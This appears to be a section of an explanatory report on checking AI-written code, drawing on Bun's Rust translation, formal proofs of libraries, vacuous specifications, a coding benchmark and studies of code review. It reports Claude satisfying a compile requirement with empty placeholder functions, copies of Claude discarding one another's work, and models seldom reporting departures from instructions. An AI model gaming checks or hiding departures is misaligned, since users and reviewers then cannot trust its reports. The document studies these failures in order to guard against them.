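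Weaker checks helped less. Sumner once asked for all the parts of the program to compile, meaning that the Rust compiler would accept the code as valid. Claude met this requirement by replacing the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which also compile. Sumner changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

Even the full set of tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before the translation, which is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. He has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but has a different meaning, much like the C function. In simplified form, one of them was:

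```
assert(insert(file) == expected)          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected)   // Rust
```

Zig runs the first line in every version of the program, so it always inserts the file. Rust leaves the second line out of the version that users receive, so that version doesn't insert the file. Developers who tried their own test version saw nothing wrong.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model the company had not yet released, so other teams could not have matched his results at the time. But anyone can download the new Bun and run it, and it has few regressions for a change of this size. The set of tests is harder to copy than the model, because many users have nothing similar to check against. A user who asks for noughts and crosses with a reversed rule, for example, has no older program to compare the output with.

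### What a proof covers

Tests try particular inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest use of this idea so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The work started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications,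 and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs while working on the proofs.

The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Almost everyone wants this, and the existing tests already specified it, so Claude had little to misread. But a library that decodes pictures could meet this guarantee and still return a blank image for every file.

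A proof shows that a program matches its written specification, but the specification may differ from what the user meant. If someone wants noughts and crosses reversed, so that three in a row loses, but writes that three in a row wins, a program can be proved correct and still play the wrong game.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. A function should return *r*, the largest number in a list. A correct specification is

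*r* is in the list, and *x* ≤ *r* for every *x* in the list

If the model instead writes only *r* ≥ 0, a verifier (software that checks such claims) will accept a function that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Vempaty and colleagues studied how often verified programs are wrong, using a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the program and the proof. On two sets of programming tasks, 11.48 and 14.82 per cent of the verified programs failed tests the model had not seen. They note that a failed test does not always mean a faulty specification, since the tests or the surrounding software could also be wrong.

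They also reran an earlier system with the same model. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of its programs on one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. The system's design did not require such statements, so the model was not at fault, but anyone who saw only the 99.1 per cent figure would have been badly misled.

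People therefore still have to read the specifications, even if models get better at writing proofs. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the company Succinct reports that when it formalised a research paper, making the definitions and theorem statements checkable by people took more effort than the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. Their employer sells help with this work, but the results from Vempaty and colleagues support their view.

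### Ordinary programming work

Most requests come with neither a million tests nor a formal specification. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) estimates how well models handle such requests by the standards of a project's maintainers. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop it being accepted into the project, and otherwise receives a weighted score for quality. When the test appeared in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3 per cent.

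Maintainers might accept more than half of Opus 5.5's work, even though its average score is 45.5. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts a solution as a pass if it meets every blocking criterion, whatever its score. Since no solution can score more than 100, at least 45.5 per cent of the solutions must have passed. If the passing solutions averaged 75, the pass rate would be 61 per cent.

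The standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution used for grading differs from the change the project accepted. Audits often found subtle cases that the accepted change had missed, so some of the human work would presumably lose marks too.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, observes that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. They do worse with unstated constraints, such as reusing the project's existing code or fixing the same bug in a second place. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from underspecified instructions, and a user who knows the project's requirements can reduce it by writing them down.

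Results from a real company look more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes) a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

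This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that errors stayed rare, because a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were looking less closely. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For example, if 2 per cent of changes contain a serious error and the team discovers half of them, it reverses 1 per cent of changes. If the error rate doubles and the team discovers only a quarter, it still reverses 1 per cent. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

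People often seem to scrutinise AI-written changes less than other changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure for other changes was 46 per cent, so reviewers had become less thorough with both.

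### Five measures and their evidence

Of the measures open to a user, stating which source takes precedence has the best experimental support. One such sentence reversed most of the agents' choices when instruction files and code conflicted. Adding it takes almost no effort, but it helps only with conflicts the user foresees.

It makes sense to test the changed rule first because a default is most likely to return there. With reversed noughts and crosses, the user could give the computer two marks in a row, leave several squares free and see whether it completes the line. This takes seconds, and Jia and colleagues' results support putting a game directly into the relevant situation. Nobody appears to have measured how much it helps to run this test before the others, but a user who finds the fault early at least wastes less work.

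Sumner did something similar on a larger scale by translating three of Bun's 1,448 files before starting the rest. The trial did not reveal every problem. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began setting aside and discarding one another's unfinished work, which could hardly have happened with three files.

One reason to have someone other than the model write the tests is that a model that misreads a rule may build the same misreading into its tests. The tests for Bun and Vendetect existed before Claude worked on the code, so they could not contain its mistakes, and both sets caught errors that looked like sound work. These are two favourable examples with no comparison group. A user with no existing tests can get part of the benefit by writing down a few inputs and their expected results before seeing the program.

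Asking for a list of departures from the instructions also has experimental support. In the experiment with outdated instruction files, Codex CLI rarely reported the conflict unless the file asked it to, although the sentence that asked for this also told it which source to follow. An empty list is hard to interpret because the model may miss a departure or fail to report it. Suppose a model departs from instructions in 10 per cent of tasks and never reports a departure that did not happen. If it lists 75 per cent of its departures, an empty list lowers the chance that it departed from 10 to 2.7 per cent. If it lists only 20 per cent, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent. A direct question about a particular requirement may work better, as it did when Greenblatt asked Claude about his unfinished conversion.

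The last measure is to have a second model review the work. Sumner gave each code change to at least two other copies of Claude, which couldn't see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. He doesn't report how many faults they missed, but the 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests.

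Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. Many departures from instructions also rarely cause such failures. The simplest method worked best, so a user may not need an elaborate system to check for departures.

Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. They also worried about relying on it too much.

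A reviewer checking compliance needs the user's original request. Sumner's reviewers could look for faults such as memory errors without the request, because those are wrong in any program. But a reviewer that sees only the code for reversed noughts and crosses might well report the reversed rule as a bug.

A second reviewer is also worth less than the first. In the contract example, the lawyer's check left an expected loss of $20. A second check that catches 80 per cent of errors, independently of the first, is worth up to $16. If it tends to miss the same errors as the lawyer, and catches only a tenth of those the lawyer missed, it is worth $2. Two copies of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so a model from another developer, or a few tests written by the user, may well be a better second check even if it catches fewer errors on its own.
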